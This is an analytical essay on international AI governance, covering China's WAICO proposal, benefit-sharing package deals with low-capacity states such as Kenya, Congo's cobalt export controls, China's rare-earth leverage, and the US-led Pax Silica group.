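China has its own organization for countries that want both a voice in AI governance and access to the technology. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Its stated purposes were to spread AI's benefits, narrow the gap between countries, and align their development plans, rules and technical standards. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, but attending the meeting did not commit any of them to join.

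Li announced neither a budget nor voting rules, and both matter to prospective members. An organization that holds training courses in Shanghai would be useful to Zambia. It would be much more useful if it also gave Zambia a vote on technical standards, and more useful still if it had money for data centres.

China's promises of models and training are more believable than its promises of large amounts of hardware. Chinese developers already release capable open-weight models, and China gives up almost nothing when other countries use them. But chips are scarce in China, so every chip that goes to Africa is one that a Chinese laboratory cannot use.

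China probably has several motives. A ministry that builds its services on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud computing and maintenance. If WAICO's members adopt standards that Chinese companies helped write, those companies will find it easier to sell to the members. Mills reports that China is exploiting the gap left by the exclusion of the 118 states, and that its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 combined rules centred on the UN with more open-source cooperation for developing countries. China's request that the UN be the main channel is in some tension with its running a separate organization from Shanghai.

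Recipients can still benefit from the offer despite these motives. The United States also wants customers for its technology, and it made its own offer of shared benefits at the Security Council. A low-capacity state can gain from the rivalry as long as accepting one offer does not prevent it from accepting the other.

### Would a wider say make the rules stronger?

The usual worry is that rules everyone helps to write end up demanding very little. The Center on International Cooperation partly agrees in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), saying that including every state gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

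How far this is true depends on the decision rule. Suppose the strongest restraint rules that three states would accept have strengths of 2, 5 and 8. Under consensus the least willing state decides, so the agreed rule has a strength of 2. Adding two states that would accept up to 6 and 7 changes nothing, while adding one that would accept only 1 lowers the strength to 1. Adding members can never strengthen a consensus rule, and weakens it only if a newcomer is less willing than every existing member. The United States already rejects binding global limits, so bringing in Nigeria or even Argentina would do little to weaken a restraint rule further.

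Under majority voting, new members can make a rule stronger. The original three states would pass a rule of strength 5, but with the two newcomers at 6 and 7, a majority would pass a rule of strength 6. But the state at 2 can refuse to join, which would defeat the purpose if it is a leading state.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows both effects. Governments negotiated it in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and a South African diplomat chaired the talks. African states, many of which had minefields to clear, helped resist the exceptions that the United States wanted. In December, 122 states signed the resulting complete ban. The United States, China and Russia stayed out. The treaty could still do much good without them because many other countries used or produced mines. Very few countries can train a frontier model, so the same absences would weaken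 an AI treaty more.

Some countries outside the West support strict AI rules. In September, the leaders of more than 20 countries joined an appeal launched by Finland and Norway for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards for frontier models. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that the supporters included African and Asian governments, so giving more countries a say would bring in some that want strict rules.

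Anti-misuse rules are more vulnerable to dilution because low-capacity states, which find compliance hardest, may well be the least willing members. Cai and Guan recommend letting such states take on obligations in phases. Phasing would look weaker on paper than a single deadline for everyone, but a duty that Fiji has no staff to carry out does not stop hackers. Phasing would weaken a rule in practice only if states that could comply used it to delay.

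Open models are a harder case. Gruver-Barr and LaForge opposed licences for AI models because these would favour large incumbents, and they called attempts to contain the models' spread "quixotic". Many developing countries have the same interest in openness. But open models have become much more useful to attackers since 2023. If giving developing countries more say kept these models freely available, low-capacity states would gain technology they could afford, and they would also face more attackers with fewer people to stop them. Their governments may reasonably accept that trade, but other countries would bear some of the harm too.

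### Does new capacity reduce dependence?

A country can build a data centre and still depend on foreign suppliers for nearly everything inside it. Cai and Guan warn of "re-dependence", in which a state gains new abilities but becomes tied to suppliers in new ways. Chatham House says the usual choice is between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

Chatham House suggests that countries reduce this dependence by pooling computers and expertise. Brazil's national plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative to build "AI factories", data centres for developing and running models, offers models in African languages and charges in local currencies. These projects would give users more choice and keep more skilled work at home, but they would still depend on the chip supplier. Cassava Technologies, the pan-African company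 best known for such data centres, uses Nvidia's processors, so an American export ban could halt its expansion.

Open-source software shows a similar pattern. Cai and Guan cite Stanford's AI Index on contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Regions outside the United States and Europe now contribute more than Europe and nearly as much as the United States. Those regions include China, so the figures are weak evidence about countries like Kenya or Fiji. Cai and Guan also find that frontier models and hardware remain concentrated despite this growth.

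Even so, a state can improve its bargaining position just by moving some of its dependence to a second supplier. In the earlier example, H and its allies restricted chip sales, which left L with −3 if talks failed. L therefore accepted an anti-misuse rule that left it 2 worse off. Suppose a second supplier now offers L chips and models good enough to raise its no-agreement outcome to −1. L will then refuse the same rule. To regain L's agreement, H must pay L at least 1 or restore the restraint rule, which would also leave H 1 worse off.

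L can lose this advantage if it builds its public services around the second supplier. If L would have to spend 2 to replace that supplier, the supplier can raise its prices by almost 2 before L leaves, and L's no-agreement outcome falls back to nearly −3. The cost of switching again therefore largely determines whether new capacity reduces dependence.

Cai and Guan propose contract clauses against lock-in. Their proposal came from a Chinese university at a Chinese government conference, yet it would apply to Chinese suppliers as well as American ones. Such clauses could let a ministry take its data with it in a standard format or keep using a model after the contract ends. Open-weight models already give some of this protection, because users keep their copies. But the developer can stop releasing new versions, and an old model may soon be inadequate for cyber defence.

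The cheapest useful capacity may be the ability to test AI models. Training a frontier model is far beyond Kenya's means, but a small team of engineers could check how well American and Chinese models answer medical questions in Swahili, and what each would cost to replace. With those results, the government could choose between suppliers and credibly threaten to leave one. The team could examine an open-weight model without permission, but it would need the developer's cooperation to do more than query a closed one. That is a reason to write access for testers into the contract before signing.

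## The view that a package deal can bring both sides in

Supporters of a package deal propose an exchange in which leading states would offer technology, money or restraint, and other states would accept and enforce duties on safety and security. A contract that lets Kenya test a foreign supplier's model does not by itself make a leading state safer, so supporters would make such access part of the exchange.

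The case for an exchange depends on each side being able to do something more easily than the other. The United States could easily let Kenya's cyber defenders use restricted American models, but it cannot police Nairobi. Kenyan police can investigate a gang there that attacks American banks, but they have little reason to put that ahead of crimes against Kenyans. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that most states will support binding rules on extreme risks only if the deal also gives them access to AI. The foundation would leave content rules, data policy and industrial strategy to each state, which might make the deal easier for India to accept.

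Continuing access also eases the commitment problem, much as annual instalments do, because either side can stop if the other does.

Compliance may also burden poorer countries less than negotiators assume. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* disputes the idea that safety duties mainly delay AI's benefits in the Global South. For example, a hospital may adopt a model sooner if it can check whether the model is reliable. If so, poorer countries would accept the duties in return for a smaller payment.

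### What leading states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, is the most detailed survey of possible offers. They find three motives for benefit sharing. Some supporters want economic growth and better public services in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, the ability of a country to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third motive is geopolitical, and its goals include getting other states to adopt safety standards, reducing the pressure to race, improving shared security and winning partners against a rival.

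These motives can conflict. A government that wants partners will attach conditions to its help, which can reduce the recipient's control over its own technology. Shared security is easier to reconcile with the other motives because the giver benefits directly. The United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a satellite collision could harm everyone.

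Leading states could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money. Sharing resources such as compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods gives the recipient the most independence but also carries the most risk. Each resource is of little use without the others. Finished systems are quicker to share, through an application, an open model or an API (a connection that lets outside software use a model without holding a copy). Subsidies for access could matter a great deal, since a ChatGPT subscription in January 2025 cost at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country.

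Money is the most flexible of the three, because a recipient can spend it on clinics or roads instead of AI. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or set up a global fund that owns shares in AI companies. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies would find this promise easier to make while such profits were still unlikely.

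### Five obstacles

Benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI widely on their own. Dennis and colleagues accept this possibility, since most of the world could already download models near the frontier and prices were falling, but they reply that heavy use was still expensive for many people. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Redundancy is a bigger problem for a package deal than for aid, because Kenya has no reason to accept a duty in return for something it can download anyway.

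Sharing the benefits may also be too difficult. Governments and companies would have to give up money or scarce chips, and most rich countries already miss the UN's target for foreign aid. Nobody has settled whether to divide the benefits equally between states or by population. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with internet connections and specialized tools for health or farming while governments negotiate the rest. That is sensible, but these early steps would not show whether a binding exchange can work, because recipients would owe nothing in return.

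Wider access could make AI more dangerous, either by helping attackers or by drawing more developers into a race. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm could entirely outweigh the benefits. They suggest audits, keeping the most capable models behind APIs, and having cloud companies check that nobody uses shared compute to train a dangerous model. These safeguards require the provider to keep some control, and they cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

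Geopolitics may stop leading states from sharing what matters most. They could hold back only the capabilities relevant to national security, but Dennis and colleagues admit this would be difficult and might leave little worth sharing. The cyber tests of 2026 support their doubt, since OpenAI's general-purpose models were very good at breaking into networks.

The last problem is coercion. A leading state could restrict trade that would otherwise have happened, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. In the bargaining model, H did this when it cut off L's chips so that a bad deal looked better to L than no deal. A generous offer could also become coercive once a country's hospitals depended on the provider's models. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design the schemes and providers to give credible assurances. The assurances matter more, because a role in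 the design would not stop a provider from cutting off the service.

A moral objection applies even to a generous package. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventions draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up together. If they are right, a leading state that makes basic access conditional is demanding something in return for what it already owes people. Negotiators could partly avoid this objection by keeping basic health and education tools outside the bargain and attaching conditions only to restricted models and large amounts of compute.

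### Three early designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Members could refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries advanced chips. National regulators would inspect firms in their own countries, which would help leading states protect their secrets. A small state could ask the organization to monitor firms on its behalf.

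Civil aviation provides a precedent. The UN's aviation body audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of countries that fail to meet the standards. Countries can also get help to meet them. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that members should have to apply the trade restrictions to keep their own certificates. A state that punishes a violator normally loses some trade, so each state hopes another will do it. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own market access. But the arrangement could collapse if a major market left and others followed.

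The second design, NPT+, takes its name from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a system in which a few states keep the most dangerous technology and agree on norms for using it. Other states give it up and receive economic benefits, possibly including API access. Tracking chips as they cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside data centres, so leading states should find this easier to accept than verified limits on their own work. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

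They expect three difficulties. Excluded states will try to weaken the restrictions, as will companies that want to sell to them. Leading states may overlook violations by their friends. AI, except perhaps for chips, is probably harder to track than nuclear technology. Even if the system worked, it would divide the world into states with the technology and states without it. Excluded states would tolerate it only if they could get AI's benefits without holding the risky systems or the chips needed to build them.

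In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping outsiders from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. The states that gained most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose among subsidized models, dedicated compute, training and cash, and would help shape the whole agreement from the start.

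| Design | Who pays | Who receives | What is conditional | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Founding states, and firms that need licences | Certified states, through trade and help with monitoring | Sales of AI products and possibly purchases of chips | The organization checks states, and national regulators usually check firms |
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Leading states | States that give up the restricted technology | Economic compensation and access to AI services | Mainly governments, by tracking exports |
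| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | States that gain most from AI | Members, especially in the Global South | Chips, cloud computing and models | International inspectors, other members and powerful states' intelligence services |

NPT+ requires the least from the leading states. Certification would hold them to the same minimum standards as everyone else, but its penalties would be hard to use against them. The European Union might be able to refuse uncertified American AI, but Kenya could hardly do so without hurting itself more than the United States.

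O'Keefe also warns that a recipient might leave the group and keep the chips and model weights it had received. If the provider instead gave access over the internet, it could cut off a recipient that left. But this would also make recipients easier to coerce and could make them more dependent on the provider.

### Proposals since 2024

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty on secure chips and an American-led project in which allies would train a frontier model together. Users in the participating countries would get access to the model through an API. Belfield compares benefit sharing with agreements on biological diversity, in which developing countries have genetic resources or biosafety to offer in return. In this comparison, poorer countries have something to offer on AI too, because misuse of AI on their territory could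 also threaten rich countries.

Other proposals rely less on one country's allies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes raising money through funds at the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, combined with controlled technology transfers. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford, combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also covers what recipients need before they can use what they receive.

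Proposed penalties have become more gradual. O'Keefe relied on the threat of expulsion, which is hard to believe when the violation is small. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes first requiring a state that breaks the rules to correct the problem and accept closer monitoring. The state could lose chips or access to shared compute only for serious or repeated violations.

That proposal also depends on chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying how their owners use them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no such mechanism is yet reliable enough for governance. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on ordinary inspections and records.

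### A sample package

The package below is an illustration and not any government's proposal. It would last five years. A leading state would provide benefits each quarter, and Kenya would carry out its duties over the same period. A panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair would settle disputes.

| Clause | Cost | Main beneficiary | Check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber defence.** The leading state gives Kenya supervised use of its best models, and engineers to help repair public networks. | The leading state pays for both and accepts some risk of misuse. | Kenyan hospitals, utilities and government offices | The panel compares usage logs with the promised service. | If the leading state falls short, Kenya may suspend chip inspections. If Kenya uses the models to attack others, it loses them but keeps emergency help. |
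| **Compute credits.** The leading state pays for cloud computing from suppliers that Kenya chooses. | The leading state pays. | Kenyan universities, clinics and start-ups | An outside auditor publishes how much compute users received. | An advance deposit covers missed payments. If Kenyan users break the safety rules, they lose their credits. |
| **Chip security.** Kenya makes large data centres register their chips, protect them from theft and identify major customers. | Kenyan operators and inspectors bear it, with help from the leading state in the first year. | The leading state, and anyone whom thieves could harm with the chips | Inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with sales records. | An operator that cannot account for its chips may not import more. |
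| **Incident reporting.** Each government warns the other within 72 hours of learning about a serious AI incident that could harm it. | Both need staff and may have to admit embarrassing failures. | Both, but especially the country under attack | The panel compares warnings with security firms' reports. | The panel publishes late warnings. Repeated lateness increases the credits if the leading state is at fault and reduces them if Kenya is. |
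| **Action against misuse.** Kenya investigates AI-assisted attacks from its territory and shares evidence. | Kenya pays for police, prosecutors and courts. | Foreign victims, and Kenyan victims of the same gangs | Police from a third country review a sample of cases. | Kenya gets help and a deadline, then loses part of the next quarter's credits. |

Cyber defence may be the most useful thing the leading state can offer, because Kenya cannot easily buy the most restricted models elsewhere. Model time would also be fairly cheap if a defensive search cost about $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network did. The clause includes engineers because Kenya would still need people to install the repairs. Supervision matters because a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

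The chip clause concentrates on security and on the customers of large data centres, and does not set rules on who may buy chips. It is limited in this way because *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits in international oversight of companies that provide compute and in monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits in governing how chips are distributed.

The deal has to require both governments to report. If Australia had had the same clause with the United States in June 2026, the US government would have had to warn Australia within three days of learning about the OpenAI agent on the Australian government website. The clause would not help if OpenAI told neither government, so the leading state would also need a domestic law requiring companies to report quickly.

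The misuse clause is the easiest to abuse. A target for arrests could encourage police to arrest the wrong people, and a government could call its critics cyber criminals. The reviewers should therefore judge whether Kenya handled requests competently, and Kenya should be free to refuse any request about political speech.

This package places no limits on the leading state, which gives Kenya technology and money but remains free to build whatever it likes. That makes the deal easier for Washington to accept, but it would not satisfy a government whose main fear is an accident at an American or Chinese laboratory. Such a government could ask for a clause requiring independent tests before the release of a frontier model. Kenya should refuse the package if the credits and cyber help are worth less to it than the cost of the new police and inspectors.

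### Dependence and pooled provision

A package like this might make Kenya safer while tying it more closely to the United States. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that benefit sharing is likely to concentrate power further if the United States uses it to strengthen its own position. Developing countries would then have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and might gain little ability to build or bargain for themselves. Wiaterek and Snoeij also object to the word "sharing" because it can disguise dependence.

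Some American policy advice supports their concern. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier compute of their own. It also called for safeguards so that data-centre partnerships would not let Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates overtake the United States in compute. A partner could get excellent applications under this policy and still be unable to replace its supplier.

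American policy can also change quickly. In its last days the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by May 2025 the Trump administration had signalled it would repeal the rule before it took effect. A government that had planned its data centres around its group would have had to redo those plans.

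Wiaterek and Snoeij want developing countries to work out what they can demand together. They suggest that India could lead, because American AI companies badly want access to its market. Indian leadership might produce better terms, but India's interests differ from Fiji's or Kenya's, and it could use its leverage mainly for itself.

Supporters of benefit sharing reply that countries could provide the technology jointly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to underserved countries. The paper compared it with Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines. The Future of Life Institute (2026) expected in February that the AI summit in New Delhi would produce a plan for a similar project, a publicly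 funded "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European states run together.

Pooling reduces dependence because no single government can decide to cut off a user. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends shared public compute with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, with development banks helping to cover the cost. It also calls for open standards and for letting users move their work between providers. ICT4Peace points to Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, as an example of what a public body can offer. If a pool used such models, its members could keep running their copies after a dispute.

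A pool that bought its chips from Nvidia would still be exposed to an American export ban. Buying some chips from Huawei would reduce that risk, but Huawei has few to spare, and the United States might refuse to contribute to a pool that used them.

Leading states may also contribute less to a system they cannot switch off. As a compromise, the pool's members could vote on whether to suspend a country that broke the rules. Trager and colleagues describe how the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainably produced wood, gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic members. An AI pool could similarly require a majority of both suppliers and recipients for any suspension. The United States could not then cut off Kenya by itself, but recipients could also block penalties that other recipients deserved.

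## What low-capacity states can offer or withhold

Kenya could insist on a vote over suspensions from a shared AI pool only if it had something to withhold when the United States refused. Sceptics such as Leicht think leading states need very little from other countries on AI governance. Whether the sceptics are right depends on what those countries control, how quickly a leading state could replace it, and which side would suffer more if they withheld it.

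Withholding something can also hurt the state that does it, which can weaken its threat to do so. In the bargaining model, H and L divide a joint gain of 5 equally if neither gets anything without a deal. Suppose instead that L will impose an embargo if the talks fail. If the embargo would cost H 2 and L 1, dividing the surplus over that outcome equally gives L 3 and H 2. If it would cost H 1 and L 2, L gets only 2, less than the 2.5 it would have received without the threat.

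The table gives rough judgements about the main assets.

| Asset | Concentration | Time to replace | Who suffers more if the holder withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Very high, with about three quarters of mined supply from one country | Months to switch some batteries, years to open mines | Buyers at first, then probably the producer |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Low, though spare electricity is scarce | One to several years | Usually the host, which loses investment |
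| Markets | High for the European Union and India, very low for Kenya | Years for a large market | Often the holder's own users |
| Data and skilled labour | Low for routine work, higher for engineers | Weeks for routine work, years for engineers | Usually the workers |
| UN votes | One for each of 193 states | Immediate, unless many states act together | Neither side loses much |
| Policing | Each state controls its own territory | Better defences can replace part of it | Foreign victims, unless their governments retaliate |

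### Congo's cobalt

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a useful test case because few poor countries dominate the supply of anything so completely. In September 2026 its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the General Assembly that the country's cobalt and copper made it central to the expansion of AI infrastructure. According to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), she wanted Congo to be more than the "sous-sol", or subsoil, of the world economy, and to process its own metals, train engineers and make battery components. She also proposed a UN framework to divide the value of minerals more fairly.

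Cobalt matters less to AI than Congo's share of world supply suggests. It is used mainly in batteries for electric cars, phones and laptops (BNN Bloomberg, *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries*, 2026). Data centres need backup batteries, but operators can buy cobalt-free types, such as lithium iron phosphate. Some chips and hard drives also contain cobalt, but so little that even a large price rise would add little to the cost of a server. Data centres use far more copper, for wiring and power equipment, but Congo mines only about a seventh of the world's copper.

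Tantalum gives Congo a closer link to AI hardware, because servers contain tantalum capacitors, small parts that steady the flow of electricity. But the government does not control all of the country's tantalum, and it cannot credibly threaten to withhold what armed groups are smuggling out. M23 rebels seized Rubaya, one of the world's main tantalum-mining areas, in 2024. PassBlue's *Congo Pushes for Global Rules to Manage Mineral Exploitation* (2026) describes how minerals used in electronics have helped prolong the war in the east.

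Congo has shown it is willing to restrict exports. It stopped all cobalt shipments in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas eight months later. The quotas capped exports at 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, about half the 2024 rate, according to Semafor's *DR Congo's president defends new cobalt export quota* (2025). President Félix Tshisekedi said he wanted to raise the price, and for a while the restrictions worked. The price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main cobalt export, more than quadrupled before peaking in April 2026, as MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports. That month the presidency expected large tax receipts, despite pressure from Chinese operators, according to Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026).

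The price then almost halved as demand weakened and buyers worried less about shortages. One of the government's own rules made the fall worse. Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reports that companies would lose any first-half quota they had not used by 30 June, so they hurried to ship their cobalt. In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) predicted that sellers would have to cut prices. Congo imposed a second full ban on 30 November and said it would review the ban after four months.

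Congo exported 61,441 tonnes of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, about 42% of the amount in the same period of 2024. To earn as much revenue, it needed a price roughly 2.4 times as high. The April price was well above that level, but by November the price was probably close to it, leaving little gain in revenue. Congo can still sell the cobalt it held back, though its stocks may depress future prices.

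Congo's cobalt restrictions are also poorly suited to a dispute over American AI. Most Congolese cobalt goes to refineries in China, where Shanghai Metals Market described a shortage of raw material. If Congo banned cobalt exports to press the United States to accept limits on frontier models, the ban would hurt China first. It would also help Indonesia, the second-largest producer, win customers.

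Congo's other trade restrictions have had commercial aims too. *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (Mining Weekly, 2026) describes a 29 June order that banned exports of partly processed ore to force companies to refine it in Congo. *DR Congo Bans Copper and Cobalt Concentrate Exports, Lifting the Copper Price* (Diarra, 2026) reports that news of the order helped push copper to its highest price since January. Congo has shown that it can move a market, but it has not yet tried to exchange minerals for a say in AI rules.

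Congo would also have to decide which of its needs comes first, because it will find it hard to use its minerals to demand a seat in negotiations over AI while it needs American help with a war. A partnership signed in December 2025 gives American investors the first chance to bid for certain Congolese mineral projects. Washington has also mediated between Congo and Rwanda, although President Tshisekedi insisted that this did not mean he would auction off the country's minerals, MyJoyOnline reported.

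### China's rare-earth controls

China has used export controls to win the kind of concession that Congo has not won. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Manufacturers use these magnets in motors, hard drives and chipmaking equipment. The following month, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets. In October, China announced wider controls, including case-by-case reviews of exports of rare earths used to make advanced chips.

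Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States reduced a tariff and suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had used minerals to gain relief from technology controls.

China could do this because it dominates processing as well as mining. It processes between 60% and more than 90% of the world's critical minerals, depending on the mineral and the stage, according to a report on the investment site Webull. Its officials can use licences to supply one foreign customer and refuse another, whereas Congo loses control over its cobalt once a Chinese refinery buys it. China can also withstand the lost sales more easily, because rare earths are a tiny part of its economy.

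Even China's advantage may not last. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. At that pace, China could still win several rounds of bargaining. Congo has less time to bargain with its cobalt, because many battery makers can already do without it.

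### Sites, markets, workers and votes

A country with spare electricity and land can offer sites for data centres. Before building, a company can compare many countries and ask for tax breaks. Once the data centre is built, the company cannot move it, so the host can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. The effect is probably weaker for AI than for mines, because chips lose value within a few years and the owner can refuse to replace them. But local opposition to data centres in the United States could make foreign sites more attractive.

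Hosting can also provoke opposition at home. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned American-backed technology hub the size of 3,000 football fields. Such opposition can strengthen a government's demand for better terms, since the government can say that voters would reject the existing ones, but it can also stop the project altogether.

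Access to a market gives leverage only if the market is large. The European Union has hundreds of millions of affluent consumers, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. But Chatham House finds that the EU's AI rules have not spread abroad as its earlier technology rules did, and that the EU has softened its approach partly because it fears an American reaction. Kenya has much less leverage. Blocking an American model would hurt Kenyan businesses long before it affected the developer's shareholders.

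Workers who label data for AI companies are in a still weaker position. When Scale AI, an American company, abruptly closed its Remotasks labelling service in Kenya in March 2024, Kenya could do little because the company could get the same work done elsewhere. Experienced engineers are harder to replace, and India has many of them. But the Indian government could withhold them only by stopping them from emigrating or working for foreign companies, which would hurt both the engineers and the economy. Data in languages such as Swahili is scarce, but it matters more to companies that want African customers than to those that want to build the most capable model.

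A state can easily withhold its UN vote, but one vote changes very little. Votes become more valuable when the leading states compete for them. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and therefore needs majorities there. The United States rejects that role for the UN, so Kenya's vote gives it more influence with China than with the United States. A large bloc could trade its votes for training or a new fund, but a General Assembly resolution cannot make either country limit its models.

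### Pax Silica

The United States already trades for some of what it needs through Pax Silica, a group it leads on technology supply chains. The group's founding document, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), covers minerals, energy, chips and frontier models. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed it in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). India, the United Arab Emirates, Argentina, Germany and the EU are among those that joined later.

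The members contribute different things. South Korea makes most of the world's memory chips. Semafor's *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* reports that Washington valued Norway for its minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest. The Philippines lent the State Department land for the hub that has drawn protests, and has nickel and copper that the hub's factories could use. The State Department started a fund with $250 million. Bean's *An Unstructured U.S. Critical Mineral Strategy Takes Shape* describes the department's hope that investors such as SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates will help expand the fund to $1 trillion.

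In return, members promise in the declaration to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. Some benefits are more specific. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reports a $50 million aid package to help Panama introduce a logistics platform, and a training curriculum in advanced manufacturing that the United States is developing with Stanford University. These sums are modest; the initial $250 million fund is equal to well under 1% of American private investment in AI in 2025.

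China is outside Pax Silica, which exists largely to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. Chinese critics call it a bloc that shuts non-members out of advanced technology, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. India and Brazil were absent at the launch, though India joined within months. In November 2026, ten governments formed a narrower group by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. None of the signatories is in Africa, Latin America or the EU. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

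A small state without minerals, capital or a useful location has little to offer a group like Pax Silica. Fiji's most valuable asset may be its UN vote, which the group does not need.

Pax Silica counts against the claim that leading states need nothing from others. It fits Leicht's narrower claim better, since he accepts that the United States may want help with manufacturing and export controls. IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the group's AI statement promotes growth over restrictions. Partners have used their assets to obtain investment and the promise of technology, but there is no sign yet that any of them has obtained restraint.

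### Does weak enforcement threaten everyone?

Police cooperation is more closely connected to AI rules, because a rule against misuse cannot work without it. Supporters of global rules often argue that hackers need only one country that leaves them alone, so weak enforcement anywhere threatens everyone. In May 2000, for example, the ILOVEYOU worm spread from Manila to millions of computers around the world. Philippine prosecutors later dropped their case against the suspect because what he did was not yet a crime there.

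The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November 2026 support part of the argument. The attackers used cheap open models and resold access, so they could work from almost anywhere, without a state's help or a local AI industry.

But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so potential victims can do a lot to protect themselves without foreign police. A British hospital can install updates without Kenya's cooperation, and an American developer can close accounts that criminals have resold. Nobody can cut off access to an open model this way, so police work matters more when criminals use one.

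Hackers also operate from states with strong police forces. The ransomware gang Conti, whose attack led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022, operated largely from Russia, which has plenty of police and investigators but has long tolerated gangs that attack foreigners. Enforcement can therefore be weak because a government is unwilling to act or because it is unable to, and training will help only governments that are unable.

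Leading states can respond to weak enforcement with pressure instead of payment. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded to fight money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Listing can make foreign banks more cautious and transactions more expensive. The task force added Kenya in February 2024. Governments usually respond by passing laws and improving supervision, without being paid to do so. A similar list for AI misuse could restrict access to chips or cloud computing. This would leave L worse off without an agreement, just as H's pact with its allies did in the bargaining model.

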